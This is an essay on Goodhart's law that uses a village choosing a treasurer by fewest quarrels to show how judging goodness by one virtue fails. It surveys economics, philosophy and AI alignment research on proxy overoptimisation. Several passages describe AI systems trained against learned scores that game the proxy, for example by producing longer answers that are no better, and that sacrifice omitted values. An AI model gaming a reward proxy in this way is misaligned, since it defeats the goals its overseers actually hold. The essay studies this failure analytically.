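# Judging goodness by a single virtue: harmony, conformity and Goodhart's law

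## What it means to judge goodness by one measure

People often use a single virtue as a shortcut for judging whether someone is good. A family thinks well of the cousin who never makes a scene, and a party or congregation thinks well of the member who holds the approved opinions. The quality may be a real merit, but people let it decide their whole judgment, so they regard someone who is honest, brave and hard to get along with as a bad person. Another problem arises when the standard becomes known and carries rewards, because people can then meet it while neglecting other virtues. Economists call a general form of this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Artificial intelligence researchers also encounter it when they train a system to score well on a stand-in for what they want.

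### The village treasurer

Suppose a village needs a treasurer for its common fund, and the villagers agree that the post should go to a good person. They cannot observe a neighbour's character directly, but they can remember who has fallen out with whom, so they choose the candidate who has quarrelled least over the past ten years.

The villagers are the evaluator. Their target, the thing they ultimately care about, is the candidate's overall moral quality, which includes honesty, fairness, courage, generosity and other virtues. Their proxy, the observable quality they use in its place, is having few quarrels. Since they consider nothing else, this is single-criterion evaluation, which means judging overall goodness by one proxy alone.

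Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection, reward or training pushes the proxy upward. The village creates a lot of it by offering a salaried post with a house every year to whoever has the cleanest record, and hardly any by handing out a courtesy title once a decade. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the basic set-up in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Each possible state *s* has a true value *G(s)* and a proxy value *M(s)*. The evaluator lacks the information to act on *G*, so picks a threshold *c* and admits only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. For the village, *s* is a candidate, *M(s)* rises as quarrels fall, and a stricter limit on quarrels is a higher *c*.

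Suppose that one candidate, Ruth, has had three quarrels, all in the same spring. She found that the man in charge of the harvest money was stealing it and said so at a meeting, and his brothers have not forgiven her. Another candidate, Hugh, saw the same accounts and kept quiet. He has had no quarrels, so he gets the post.

This is static misjudgement, an error that arises before anyone responds to being measured, because the proxy leaves something out. Nobody had gamed the rule, because nobody knew of it when the quarrels happened. A candidate's generosity to poor neighbours is an omitted quality, one that matters to the target but does not affect the proxy. Ruth's honesty, however, counts against her in the tally because it caused the quarrels.

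The villagers then announce the rule for all future elections. A young man who hopes to be elected notices that the miller is short-weighing the common grain, and decides that it is none of his business. Others make similar decisions. Within a few years, quarrels and reports of theft have almost vanished, though the thefts continue. This is a Goodhart failure, in which the proxy stops tracking the target, or the target gets worse, because people are pursuing the proxy. Both have happened in the village. Every ambitious person's tally is near zero, so the tally no longer helps anyone tell an honest candidate from a timid one, and the candidates behave worse than before.

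Both errors can put the wrong person in charge of the fund, but fixing one may not fix the other. It would help Ruth if the villagers found out more, starting with what the quarrels were about. Keeping the rule secret would not help her, since she lost while it was secret. The silence about the miller comes from the reward, so secrecy might help there, as might a smaller prize or an outside check on the accounts. Better information is less certain to help once people are responding to the reward. If the village began to award points for each theft exposed, Ruth would get the credit she deserves, but every ambitious candidate would have a reason to accuse somebody. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) makes the same distinction for metrics in general, treating the choice of a measure closer to the true goal and the response of the people measured as separate problems that interact.

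A very selective evaluator can run into Goodhart's law even before any candidate has heard of the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relation between goal and proxy. One of their four mechanisms requires no reaction from anybody, because picking the top scorer from a large field also selects for whatever error the score contains.

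### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law began as a half-joking remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many used a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the total money in an economy, as a guide. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had had the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had picked.

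Something similar happened in Britain after the Bank of England lifted its ceilings on lending in 1971. Commercial banks bid so hard for deposits that a company could at times profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which increased the measured money supply with little real trade to match. In *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, the historian Duncan Needham (2011) describes the Bank's equations for the demand for money as "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

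Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney, drew a general lesson: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a recollection reproduced in centralbankonline's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and concedes that an oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the old relations anyway. The monetary episode is therefore thin evidence for a law, but it did produce a clear statement that control itself can spoil a correlation, even one that held up well while people only watched it. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that because the Chancellor's new target for sterling M3, the government's preferred money total, was too ludicrous for anyone to heed, the figure would presumably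 become trustworthy again.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is the score that people aim at, which in the village is the tally of quarrels. That tally is a proxy for the villagers' own target, which is goodness.

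Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's, since it applies to any measure, not just to a statistical regularity. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, quotes the surrounding passage at length. The passage discusses examinations at Cambridge, where a proposal of 1792 would have had examiners mark every answer with a number. Strathern writes that with measurement "came a new morality of attainment". Once examiners could measure performance, people could set a level and expect one another to reach it. The more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes one candidate from another, even if no one cheats. In the village, too, a clean record would soon become the least that anyone expects of a decent person, and people could then learn very little about Hugh from his.

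The American social psychologist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a parallel law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He probably did so earlier, since a version of the paper dates from a 1974 meeting in Hungary. Campbell describes two laws. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

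Campbell's police example shows why the two should be kept separate. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupts the indicator. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to a long list of other unsolved burglaries, some of which, according to the researcher whose work Campbell cites, the burglar had probably not committed. Such bargains corrupt justice as well as the statistic. Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of a useful statistic, while Campbell's also covers the harm to whatever the statistic was about. That harm is more serious for judgements of character, because a village can live with an uninformative tally more easily than with neighbours who have learned to ignore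 theft.

Campbell also illustrates the effect of pressure by comparing voting and the census in Chicago. The city protected its voting with elaborate safeguards and its census with very few, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything. Campbell admits that the evidence for both laws is "predominantly anecdotal", and so is the Chicago case, but it separates the quality of a measure from the stakes attached to it.

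Read literally, Goodhart's sentence is false. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Unintended Consequences*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. People who wash their hands more catch fewer diseases, and the correlation still holds even though governments have pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Smith's example doesn't meet that condition, because washing removes germs whatever a person's reason for doing it. A low count of quarrels, by contrast, went along with good character only while nobody had a reason to keep the count low. People, unlike beams, "do not simply lie there" when measured, as Alison Wolf remarked in a talk on educational assessment, and they are least likely to do so when their futures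 depend on the result.

None of these writers was discussing moral character. Campbell even urged evaluators to refuse to use their methods on individuals, and to assess policies rather than the students or welfare recipients who live under them. The reason was partly moral and partly, Campbell cheerfully admitted, cowardice, since people whose interests are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. Applying the law to personal goodness therefore extends it. The extension seems reasonable where the same conditions hold: there is an indicator, a decision depends on it, and people can change the indicator by means other than being good. Evaluators have to check case by case whether these conditions hold.

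### Hypocrisy, prejudice and moral disagreement

The villagers are right that Hugh is peaceable, since he dislikes quarrels and avoids them. Their mistake lies in what they infer from this. Hypocrisy is a different fault, in which the person being judged pretends to a virtue, and Hugh pretends to nothing. Once the rule is public, some candidates will no doubt smile at neighbours they detest, so a Goodhart failure can produce hypocrites, but it can also happen without them. Another candidate may come to believe sincerely that a good neighbour keeps quiet about the miller, a change that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

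Prejudice differs from judging by a single virtue because its criterion has no moral content. If the villagers had picked their treasurer by accent or surname, an objector would only need to point out that neither has anything to do with honesty. But they tallied quarrels, and peaceableness is a merit, so Ruth's defenders have the harder job of arguing that it is one merit among several. The two faults can occur together, for instance if the villagers remember a woman's quarrels and forget a man's.

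Moral disagreement is the hardest of these to tell apart from single-criterion evaluation. Suppose a villager knows everything about Ruth, including the theft, the money she saved and the years of resentment that followed, and concludes that she did more harm than good. The villager may be wrong, but has considered the same qualities as Ruth's defenders and weighted them differently. A fair test is whether further facts could change the verdict. A villager who would think better of Ruth if the stolen sum had been ten times larger is weighing several qualities, unlike one who stops listening after hearing "three quarrels".

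The rule can still be defended for a villager who might hold, on reflection, that peace among neighbours is the whole of goodness. For that person, the tally would be meant to measure only peace, and Ruth's low score would leave out nothing that mattered. Anyone who says Ruth was misjudged is assuming that evaluators care about more than they measure. Usually they do, as they show when they find the fund empty and are furious with Hugh. But the assumption needs checking against what particular people say and do. Where it is false, the disagreement is about what goodness is, and better measurement won't settle it.

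### Why a virtue makes a persuasive proxy

A stock example of Goodhart's law, repeated on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, is a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and made a great many tiny ones. Anyone who picks up such a shoe can see what went wrong, and nobody ever thought a high shoe count admirable in itself. A virtue is much easier to mistake for goodness as a whole, because people do admire it for its own sake.

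A distinction from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, helps to explain why. A subset proxy covers some of the features that make up the true value and ignores the rest. A correlated proxy need not be any part of the value; people use it because they believe the two go together. Peaceableness is both. It is a component of good character, so a villager who rewards it is rewarding something good, and it is also a sign of other components. Most village quarrels are about hedges, drink and wounded pride. Someone who stays out of them probably does have more patience and self-control than average, and perhaps more fairness. The rule can therefore pick decent treasurers for years. (Psychologists describe a further pull, the halo effect, in which a judgement of one quality colours judgements of others for which there is no separate evidence.)

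Campbell concedes that school tests may be good indicators of achievement when teachers are aiming at general competence, but they lose that value when the score becomes the aim. In one experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test.

Pursuing a proxy can serve the underlying goal to varying degrees. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) represents this as an angle θ between the direction that raises the proxy and the direction that serves the goal, with the information in the proxy given by *i* = cos θ. At *i* = 1, the two directions coincide. At *i* = 0, effort aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and below zero it does harm. For hedges and drink, the village's rule plausibly has a positive *i*, because people who stay quiet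 to keep a clean record still spare their neighbours an argument. For theft, *i* is negative. Villagers who judge the rule by its usual results will hardly notice, because thefts are much rarer than disputes over hedges, but a treasurer's character matters most when money goes missing.

Objecting to the rule is also awkward, because anyone who does can seem to favour quarrelling and may start a quarrel by speaking. The people in charge don't have much reason to look closely either. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see the figures being manipulated. A village council that can announce a year without a dispute would spoil that success by asking why nobody complained about the miller.

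## Why a proxy fails when it is pursued

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures of proxies such as the village's tally of quarrels into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from the error that every imperfect score contains. The villager with the fewest quarrels is probably more peaceable than most, but has probably also had easier neighbours. In the simplest model, the proxy *M* is the true goodness *G* plus a random error, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

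*M* = *G* + ξ

Suppose that goodness and error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Goodness then accounts for half the variance of the score, so the best estimate of a person's goodness is half that person's score. For someone who scores 4,

E[*G* | *M* = 4] = 4 × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(ξ)) = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2.

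The other 2 points are, on average, luck. A person with a goodness of 2 is still better than about 98% of people, so the villagers haven't chosen badly, but anyone who expected a 4 will be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the four mechanisms because any inexact measure produces it.

An evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for this by halving them all. That removes the disappointment, but the same candidate still comes first. A correction changes the choice only when the evaluator knows something more specific about the errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example in which true values have a variance of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with even odds. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1 and an error of +10, while a score of −8 means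 a true value of 2 and an error of −10, so the candidate with the lower score is better. Something similar might happen in the village if half the villagers lived above the tavern and the other half lived alone up the valley, because where they lived could affect their scores more than their goodness did.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection picks out cases unlike those in which people first saw the proxy work. Someone who quarrels twice in ten years is probably patient, but someone who has never disagreed with anybody may be afraid of other people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The evaluator may have learned a simplified rule that fits ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly, or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may itself change past some point, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Either way, studying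 more ordinary villagers would give little warning, because the proxy can look faultless under weak selection and then fail suddenly.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy and the goal doesn't improve. If a village council bans public meetings, there will be fewer quarrels, but the villagers won't be any kinder. *Embedded Agency* compares this to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives a less obvious example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

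An intervention can break the link between a proxy and its goal in different ways. A teacher might alter pupils' marks, which changes the proxy directly, or drill every pupil in test-taking, which changes a common cause of their scores in two different tests. In the second case, both scores may rise, but one becomes a poorer guide to the other because test-taking skill now varies less between pupils. The pupils may still be better off, so a weaker correlation is not in itself a harm.

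Adversarial Goodhart requires another person with aims of their own. In some cases, that person already has a different goal and exploits the rule to reach it, like a thief who takes care never to argue with anyone because he wants to run the village fund. In other cases, which Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, the evaluator's reward creates the motive, as it did for the young man who ignored the miller's short weights. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

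*Embedded Agency* says that as optimisation pressure grows, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, followed by the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. A village that offers a courtesy title might encounter only the first, while one that offers a salary and a house might encounter all four. This order is a rough generalisation, and more pressure does not always make things worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the effects depend on the measure, the choices open to people and their surroundings. Working out when the damage occurs requires a more specific model.

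### What happens to the omitted qualities

People have limited time and energy, so pursuing a score leaves them less for everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this tradeoff. In the model, a person gives a robot an incomplete description of what the person wants, but the mathematics applies to any pursuit of an incomplete goal.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of *L* features, each of which the person values. True utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise when any one feature rises and the others stay the same. Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are allowed, and each feature *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. The proxy includes only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and it rises with each of those. The robot may take any route through the allowed states, as long as it eventually raises the proxy as high as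 possible.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its floor there. Suppose the proxy includes harmony and omits honesty, and honesty is still above its floor in the final state. Lowering honesty slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees resources to raise harmony. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the old one cannot have been the maximum. The same argument applies at every level of honesty above the floor, however much honesty is worth, because the proxy omits it.

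Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. The best allocation gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers reward only those two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly as resources shift away from diversity and well-being. The researchers found the same pattern for every pair of features they used as the proxy.

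The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since giving up the omitted features could be worth it. The theorem also assumes that every feature uses some of a shared, limited resource. If honesty used none of it, or reduced the amount harmony needs, then cutting honesty would free no resources and the first step of the proof would fail. Whether virtues really compete in this way depends on the virtues, and the model only assumes that they do.

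### Harmony and honesty in numbers

Neth uses a smaller version of the model with only two features, called happiness and beauty, but they could equally be harmony, *x*, and honesty, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*. The possible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is below 0. Each extra unit of a feature takes up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. The best possible state has equal amounts of both, about 3.32 each, for a value of about 6.64.

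Suppose a village starts with 3 units each of harmony and honesty, for a value of 6, and then rewards harmony alone. Each virtue uses 8 units of resources, which leaves 4 of the village's 20 units spare, so harmony can rise at first without any loss of honesty. Once the spare units are used up, more harmony means less honesty.

| Harmony (*x*) | Honesty (*y*) | Value (*x* + *y*) | Honesty lost per further unit of harmony |
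|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | none yet |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | none left to lose |

The last column shows how much honesty the village gives up per unit of harmony gained at each point. Once the village has used up its resources, this rate is 2ˣ⁻ʸ. It is already unfavourable at 1.5, and it gets worse as further harmony takes more resources and giving up honesty frees fewer. Just before honesty runs out, the rate is about 19. A village that wanted both harmony and honesty would stop long before then, but the reward depends only on *x*, which is still rising.

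A poorer village might start with 2 units each of harmony and honesty, for a value of 4. It is using only 8 of its 20 units, so harmony can rise to 4 before honesty has to fall, which brings the value to 6. If the village keeps pursuing harmony, it ends in the same state as the first village, with a value of 4.25. Stopping at 6 would have been much better, but pursuing harmony alone still did slightly more good than doing nothing.

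Both paths assume that people use up spare resources before they sacrifice any honesty, but the theorem determines only the end point. A village where people gave up honesty early, through carelessness or because silence was easier, could lose value from the first day.

### When the pursuit ends worse than it began

The two villages followed the same proxy under the same limit, but only one ended up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for harm, which Neth labels Compactness. In this setting, a set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Compactness requires that, for every level of utility, the affordable states at or above that level form a compact set. Whether a state counts as affordable here depends only on its cost, not on the floors.

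If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce true utility to any given level, however low, provided that the floor under an omitted feature is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only under Compactness. The harmony example meets the condition. If the floor for honesty were −5 instead of 0, perhaps because people could lie as well as keep quiet, full pursuit of harmony would leave true utility at about 4.32 − 5 = −0.68. Lowering the floor further would reduce true utility without limit, since harmony can never exceed about 4.32.

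Neth argues that Compactness is too weak, because it specifies what would happen if the floors were low but doesn't require them to be low. The second village satisfies Compactness and still ends up better off, since honesty stops falling at 0.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level. Suppose no state can be worth less than zero. Then every affordable state is worth at least zero, and with the floors ignored those states extend to infinity, so Compactness fails. Neth shows this by passing the value *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The states are still ranked the same way, so the first village still moves from a better state to a worse one, but the condition that was supposed to explain this failure no longer applies. A moral view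 on which there is a limit to how bad a person can be would be exempt from the theorem for no good reason.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Fully pursuing the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so it must miss the best state when this condition holds. Both villages meet the condition, because the best state includes 3.32 units of honesty.

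Actual Balance is a more demanding condition. It requires some omitted feature to start above its floor, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor to be worse than the starting state. When the condition holds, fully pursuing the proxy leaves things worse than they were. A village with no honesty can achieve at most 4.25, so the first village, which began at 6, meets the condition, and the second, which began at 4, does not.

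Minimal Balance and Actual Balance also don't require goodness to be measured in units. Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states. Compactness depends on the numerical scale, because it can hold for one scale and fail for another that ranks every state identically.

When neither condition holds, pursuing a proxy fully can be the right policy, even if the proxy leaves out something of value. In one of Neth's examples, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the true value is *x* + 2*y*. If *x* is harmony and *y* is honesty, giving up a unit of harmony allows one more unit of honesty, which is worth twice as much. If neither can fall below 0, a village that rewarded honesty alone would end with no harmony but the highest value possible within the limit.

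Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap in value between the best attainable state and the state that pursuing the proxy produces, which is about 2.40 for both villages (6.64 − 4.25, calculated from unrounded figures). Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting point and the final state, which is 1.75 for the first village and −0.25, a small gain, for the second. Ideal proxy loss is the relevant figure for an evaluator who could assess a person's whole character with some effort, which is worthwhile if it uses up less than 2.40 units of value.

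Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the current world is usually somewhat well-rounded, and wiping out something important would make it worse. That seems right for a village where people mostly tell the truth. It is much less obvious for a village in a blood feud, where nearly any increase in harmony might outweigh the loss. All of these results also concern the end of the process. They don't cover how long it takes, and outside events may stop it first.

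### Errors that produce extreme scores

The budget argument relies on a trade-off between what the proxy includes and what it omits. Selecting on a proxy can also fail to produce goodness without any trade-off, when the proxy's error is independent of goodness. Earlier work had already shown that pursuing one goal can take resources from another. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, assumes independence to test whether bad outcomes require such a trade-off.

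Whether the top scorers on a proxy are actually good depends on the tails of two distributions, goodness and error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each. Human height has a light tail, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average. An extremely high score most likely comes from whichever of goodness or error produces extremes more readily. The top scorers are therefore very good if goodness varies like wealth and error varies like height, but mostly lucky if the reverse is true.

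In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the same equation, *M* = *G* + ξ, and work out several cases. They imagine an evaluator who keeps only the top-scoring fraction of candidates and steadily shrinks that fraction. In the cases below, goodness and error are independent.

| Goodness | Error | Expected goodness as selection tightens |
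|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to the ordinary average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, with the proxy close to perfect |

With normal distributions, selecting for higher scores keeps raising average goodness, even though the score becomes a poor way to rank the people at the top. In the worked case at the start of this section, the correlation between score and goodness is 0.71 across the whole population but only about 0.27 among people who score above 4. The average goodness of those people is about 2.2, and a stricter threshold would raise it further.

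With exponential errors, extra pressure eventually becomes useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors it does harm, which they call the strong form. The correlation between goodness and score turns negative among the selected candidates, so the highest scorers tend to be worse than those just above the threshold. This happens because the larger the power-law error a candidate needs to reach the threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the power law has an exponent of 5. A perfect candidate, with a goodness of 1, needs an error of at least 9 and will score 13 on average after clearing the threshold. A worthless candidate, with a goodness of 0, needs an error of at least 10 and will score 13.3 on average.

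A high overall correlation between proxy and goal protects less than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors, harm can begin once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of goodness. At a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise to select fewer than roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rule allows selecting about one person in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99. These rules are rough guides, and the thick-tailed one can be too strict. In a simulation where goodness also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, the harm began only at about one candidate in four million.

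Assuming that errors are independent of goodness is convenient, but it doesn't hold in the village. Ruth quarrelled because she was honest, so the error in her score depended on her goodness. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and study two cases in detail. They also redefine weak Goodhart to mean that expected goodness stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong Goodhart to mean that it falls to its minimum. They add a benign form, in which the correlation falls to zero while goodness keeps rising towards its maximum. Evenly spread goodness with power-law errors therefore counts as strong in the earlier paper, because the correlation turns negative, but as weak in the later one, because expected goodness falls only to the ordinary average.

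In their first case, goodness and error are both normal but may be correlated. Let *a* be the variance of goodness, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better people tend to get more flattering errors. For a high threshold *m*, the expected goodness of those who pass is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the formula gives two thirds of the threshold if the errors are independent of goodness. A covariance of +1 lowers this to 0.6, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. Errors that count against good people improve the result because anyone who scores highly in spite of them has to be very good. This doesn't help Ruth, because the formula describes the people who pass and she didn't.

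The result is benign whatever the covariance, as long as goodness varies more than the error. If the error varies more, *a* + *c* can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, expected goodness is −0.25 times the threshold, so a higher score indicates a worse person. That proxy was misleading before anyone selected for high scores, so this is a case of static misjudgement, and selection only makes the consequences worse.

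In the second case, errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones go to the people with the least goodness, as in a village where the most spectacular displays of good fellowship come from people with something to hide. Expected goodness now falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's power law has a larger exponent, which means a lighter tail. When the threshold is already high, doubling it cuts expected goodness to about a quarter if the exponent is 3 and to about a sixteenth if it is 5. Heavier tails were the danger under independence, but here lighter tails are worse because they make a huge error so improbable that only someone with almost no goodness could have produced it. This single constructed example shows that dependence can reverse the usual rule, but not how often it does.

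In one theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already relaxed the assumption that error is independent of goodness, and the outcome was even worse. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of goodness, but its tails are slightly thicker for worse people. As selection tightens, the expected goodness of those selected falls without limit. An evaluator who checked whether the scores were fair on average and equally reliable for good and bad people would find nothing wrong.

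Maier, Maier and David (2025) acknowledge in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that all these results hold for particular families of distributions. They still consider the harmful form a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, arguing that errors can grow in any of the many directions a proxy leaves unconstrained. The direct evidence is more reassuring so far. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of reward models, the learned scores used to train language models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, and that a system could then earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than before its training. We can mostly only guess at the shape of the tails for judgements of character.

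### How much pressure is too much

Simulations give some idea of how often pursuing a proxy goes too far. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, in which a program learns to collect rewards. For each world they made a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then trained the program on the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell. That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often the same failure occurs in villages or anywhere else outside the study.

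Theory also supports the idea that moderate pressure can help where strong pressure would do damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its surroundings thoroughly and maximises a fixed score based on outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than one acting at random unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. Most acceptable outcomes will be out of reach in any given situation, so the agent needs to know more than one, and the required information grows with the number it needs. One severe condition is that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so the agent learns nothing about an outcome from knowing that a similar one is good. Marklund and colleagues relax this condition by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and argue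 that the difficulty remains.

They then limit the pressure by penalising the agent for departing from its uninformed starting behaviour. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than it did at the start. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It holds only if some of the uninformed policies that look equally good beforehand are better than others, so that a proxy can be used to select the better ones. The law establishes that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

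Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a precise description of the true goal, and people use proxies because they lack one. In the village example, harmony rises steadily from 3 to 4.25, with no visible change at 3.58, where value begins to fall. To stop in time, villagers would have to notice a decline in honesty, which they aren't measuring.

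## Whether one virtue vouches for the rest

Judging people by one virtue would be safe if anyone who had one virtue had them all. The villagers could then trust peaceable people to be honest without measuring their honesty. Some ancient Greek philosophers believed that the virtues do always come together. Susan Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, asks what the Greeks could have been thinking, given that observation seems to contradict them "at every turn". Their argument is stronger than it first appears, but it wouldn't have helped the villagers choose a treasurer.

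### The argument for unity

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks the teacher Protagoras whether justice, courage, wisdom and the other virtues are like the parts of a face, which do different jobs, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras chooses the face and points out that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates replies that bravery depends on knowledge. The two agree that someone who dives into a well without knowing how is mad, not brave, and Socrates eventually defines courage as knowledge of what is and isn't to be feared. If the other virtues are also knowledge of good and bad, nobody can have one and lack the rest. The weak point in this argument is that people often seem to know what they should do and then fail to do it. Socrates has to deny that this ever happens, and argues that such people have misjudged the pleasures and pains ahead of them.

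Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, kept the link with knowledge but held that virtue also requires well-trained feelings and habits. His argument for unity relies on practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. Badhwar (2014), in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, sets out the premises:

1. Every moral virtue requires practical wisdom.
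2. Practical wisdom is one thing, which nobody has in some areas of life and lacks in others.
3. Anyone who has practical wisdom has all the moral virtues.

It follows that anyone who has one moral virtue has all of them.

Aristotle thought that virtue requires wisdom because good impulses go wrong without it. He compared a person with good impulses but no wisdom to a powerful body that cannot see and so falls heavily when it moves.

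The case for treating wisdom as one thing is that a single decision often involves several virtues. Suppose a struggling neighbour asks the treasurer for a loan from the common fund. A treasurer with no sense of fairness may lend money that other families need more, so even judging what is kind takes some sense of fairness. The philosopher John McDowell has defended the unity of the virtues along these lines.

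On the last premise, Aristotle distinguished wisdom from cleverness, which can serve any purpose. A greedy or cowardly person will misjudge what matters whenever money or danger is involved, so only someone whose desires and fears are all in good order can be wise.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only virtue in the full sense. Aristotle allowed that natural virtues, the good tendencies people are born with, can occur separately, so one person may be naturally brave and another naturally mild. The villagers have seen only that Hugh has a mild temper. To show that he has the full virtue, they would have to check that he keeps his temper for good reasons and speaks up when he should, which means checking his honesty and courage as well. So even if having one full virtue guarantees having the others, confirming that one takes as much work as confirming them all.

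### Brave murderers and divided lives

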